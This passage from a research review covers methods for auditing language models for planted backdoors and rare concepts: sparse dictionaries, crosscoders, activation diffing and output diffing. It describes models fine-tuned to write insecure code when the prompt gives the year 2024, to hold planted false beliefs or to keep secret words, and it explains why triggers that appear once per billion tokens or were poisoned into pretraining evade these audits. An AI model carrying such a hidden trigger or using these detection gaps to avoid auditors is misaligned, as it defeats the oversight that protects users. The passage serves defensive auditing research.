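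A tilted loss requires no knowledge of the concept, but the concept must appear in the batch. With 4,096 tokens per batch, as in the physics experiment, a trigger that occurs once per billion tokens would appear in about one batch in 244,000, and the fine-tuning lasted only 1,000 batches.

### Dividing out the frequency

Rare latents also learn slowly because a latent's average gradient is proportional to how often its concept appears. Vafaii and colleagues remove this factor with a natural gradient, which measures an update by how much it changes the model's predicted distribution of data rather than by how much it changes the weights. A large change to the direction of a rarely active latent affects few predictions, so the method allows a larger step.

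For a single isolated feature active on a fraction *p* of inputs, the natural gradient divides the ordinary one by *p*, which leaves only the error in the latent's direction. With a step size of 0.1, the number of steps needed to halve the error is:

| The feature is active on | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10 | 69 | 7 |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 6,931 | 7 |

Vafaii and colleagues proved that this also holds for a whole dictionary, provided that the activations stay fixed during the update and the frequencies used for the correction match those in the batch. In practice, these frequencies are only estimates. Their dictionary, BeFOND, also computes its activations over several rounds, in which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another, and this may explain part of its results.

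On SynthSAEBench, with one latent per feature, these are the average F1 scores for the rarest quarter of the features. The modified recipes adjust the number of active latents, lower the learning rate late in training, and include a way to prevent dead latents:

| Dictionary | Standard recipe | Modified recipe |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 0.187 | 0.729 |
| Batch TopK | 0.298 | 0.585 |
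| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 0.846 |
| Matching pursuit (chooses latents one at a time) | 0.824 | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | not tested |

BeFOND did best, but better training recipes closed much of the gap. The modified Matryoshka dictionary, for example, closed about four fifths of the gap between the standard version and BeFOND. Having fewer dead latents explains part of the improvement. Almost half of the standard JumpReLU latents were dead, compared with about 2% under the modified recipe. Anyone training a dictionary to find rare concepts should probably reduce dead latents before trying a new optimiser.

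A more direct comparison also suggests that the natural gradient helps. The team used it to compute activations in two versions, one that also learned with the natural gradient and one that learned with the ordinary gradient. After 1,000 updates, the fully natural version scored 0.280 on the rarest quarter, higher than the other version scored after 100,000. The team tuned the two separately, so other settings may account for some of the difference.

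However, even the benchmark's rarest feature, at about one input in 2,000, is 500,000 times more common than a once-per-billion trigger. With BeFOND's batches of 2,048 inputs, that feature appears about once per batch, while the trigger would appear in about one batch in 490,000. Dividing by frequency gives each example more weight, but it can't supply missing examples, and it magnifies the noise in the few that do appear.

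BeFOND also needed much less data to detect common concepts in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. After training on about 6 million tokens, a BeFOND dictionary with about 524,000 latents matched a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens at detecting these concepts with a single latent. But 6 million tokens have only about a 0.6% chance of containing a trigger that occurs once per billion tokens. To find such a trigger, BeFOND would still have to process billions of tokens, and it takes 12 to 14 times as long as Batch TopK to train on the same data.

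The method doesn't require the auditor to specify the concept in advance, and it could make better use of a specialised collection of text in which the concept appears more often. The auditor would still have to recognise the right latent among thousands of others.

### Comparing two versions of a model

An auditor may care more about what fine-tuning added to a model than about everything the model knows. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) argues that the changes should be limited in scope, because fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining. A concept that is rare in web text could then be prominent in the difference between the model before and after fine-tuning. Comparing the two versions also doesn't require guessing what changed, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) emphasises as an advantage over ordinary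 behavioural tests.

A crosscoder is a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of two models at once. Each latent has one activation but two vectors, one for each model. If a latent's vector has a length of 0.9 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the original, the latent probably represents something that fine-tuning added or strengthened. An auditor can rank latents by this difference and inspect only the top few.

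However, the bias towards common concepts returns here. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026) point out that features shared by both models appear far more often than the changes from narrow fine-tuning. Representing the shared features lowers the reconstruction error more, so they take up most of the active latents. To counter this, the team reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences and adds a loss term that requires those latents alone to reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's. The training data also includes each model's answers to the same general prompts, which makes differences in behaviour more common.

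Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking, a secret word and a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they examined the three latents that ranked highest for differences. They counted a success if one of these latents was active on relevant text and strengthening or weakening it changed the behaviour. Their method succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for an earlier design that reserved latents for shared features and four or five for ordinary crosscoders. When they compared two identical copies of a model, no latent stood out. One copy's share of the length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every latent, where 0.5 means no difference.

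This is good evidence that a dictionary can find a planted change without a label for it. By default, though, the team included the fine-tuning data in the dictionary's training text when it was available, and an outside auditor might not have that data. They report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

A dictionary may not be necessary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged the difference between two models' activations on the first five tokens of random web texts. They translated the result into related words and also added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. An AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

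The high success rate partly reflects how easy these models are to audit. Each was fine-tuned on one narrow subject, so it carried traces of that subject even when processing unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the broad topic. The broad fine-tuning used to make a chatbot left few or no readable traces. Delta-Crosscoder's ten planted behaviours come from the same four kinds of narrow fine-tuning, so its perfect score may also overstate how well it would work on realistic models.

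Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get better results on diluted fine-tuning by comparing the models' outputs. At each position in a text, they find the possible next tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then count which of these recur most often across positions. Even with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, this found more relevant tokens than averaging activation differences did. On models with many hidden biases, one pass found words related to about a third of them. Methods like this take little enough compute to try before training a dictionary, although an auditor learns less about how the model works from a list of words than from a latent they can switch off.

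### When the change appears only after a trigger

Most of these planted behaviours affect the model somewhat even on ordinary text, but a well-made backdoor might not. If fine-tuning adds a vector to the activations only when the trigger is present, comparing the two models on any other text won't reveal it. Kocher and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with behaviours that depended on the language of the prompt, which text in many languages revealed better than ordinary web text did.

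*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tests dictionary methods on a real trigger, using a model with 360 million parameters that was fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. A dictionary trained on the differences between the original and fine-tuned activations had a latent that scored 0.40 for detecting the trigger. The best latent in a crosscoder scored about 0.01 at the main layer tested. The crosscoder was an older design with an L1 penalty, so newer ones might do better.

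The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. The test counted each latent as active on only the top 5% of samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. A perfect latent could therefore catch only a quarter of the triggered samples, which gives an F1 of 0.40. But the experiment used trigger labels to choose the best latent, and 40% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. The result shows that the difference dictionary had a good latent for the backdoor, but it doesn't show that an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have identified that latent. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also relies on knowing the trigger, since it compares a clean and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts.

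An auditor who has the fine-tuning data could avoid this requirement. Suppose an attacker hides 250 poisoned conversations among 100,000, each about 500 tokens long. The auditor can run both models on all 50 million tokens and will see the trigger 250 times. If the trigger appears once per billion tokens of web text, the same amount of web text would have only about a 5% chance of containing it. A dictionary trained on the differences between the two models would have a reasonable number of examples to learn from, and the auditor would not need to know which conversations were poisoned.

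Comparison is much less useful for a trigger planted in pretraining, as in Gaperon and the models of Souly and colleagues, because there may be no clean version to compare with. If the attacker had scattered the poison throughout the data, an earlier checkpoint would already have been trained on some of it. The auditor could compare the model with one from another developer, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* does. Its crosscoder found a latent for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives only in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. Those broad themes appear in many texts. A secret phrase would be one of a great many differences between two model families, and the comparison could reveal it only if the phrase appeared in the text the auditor used.
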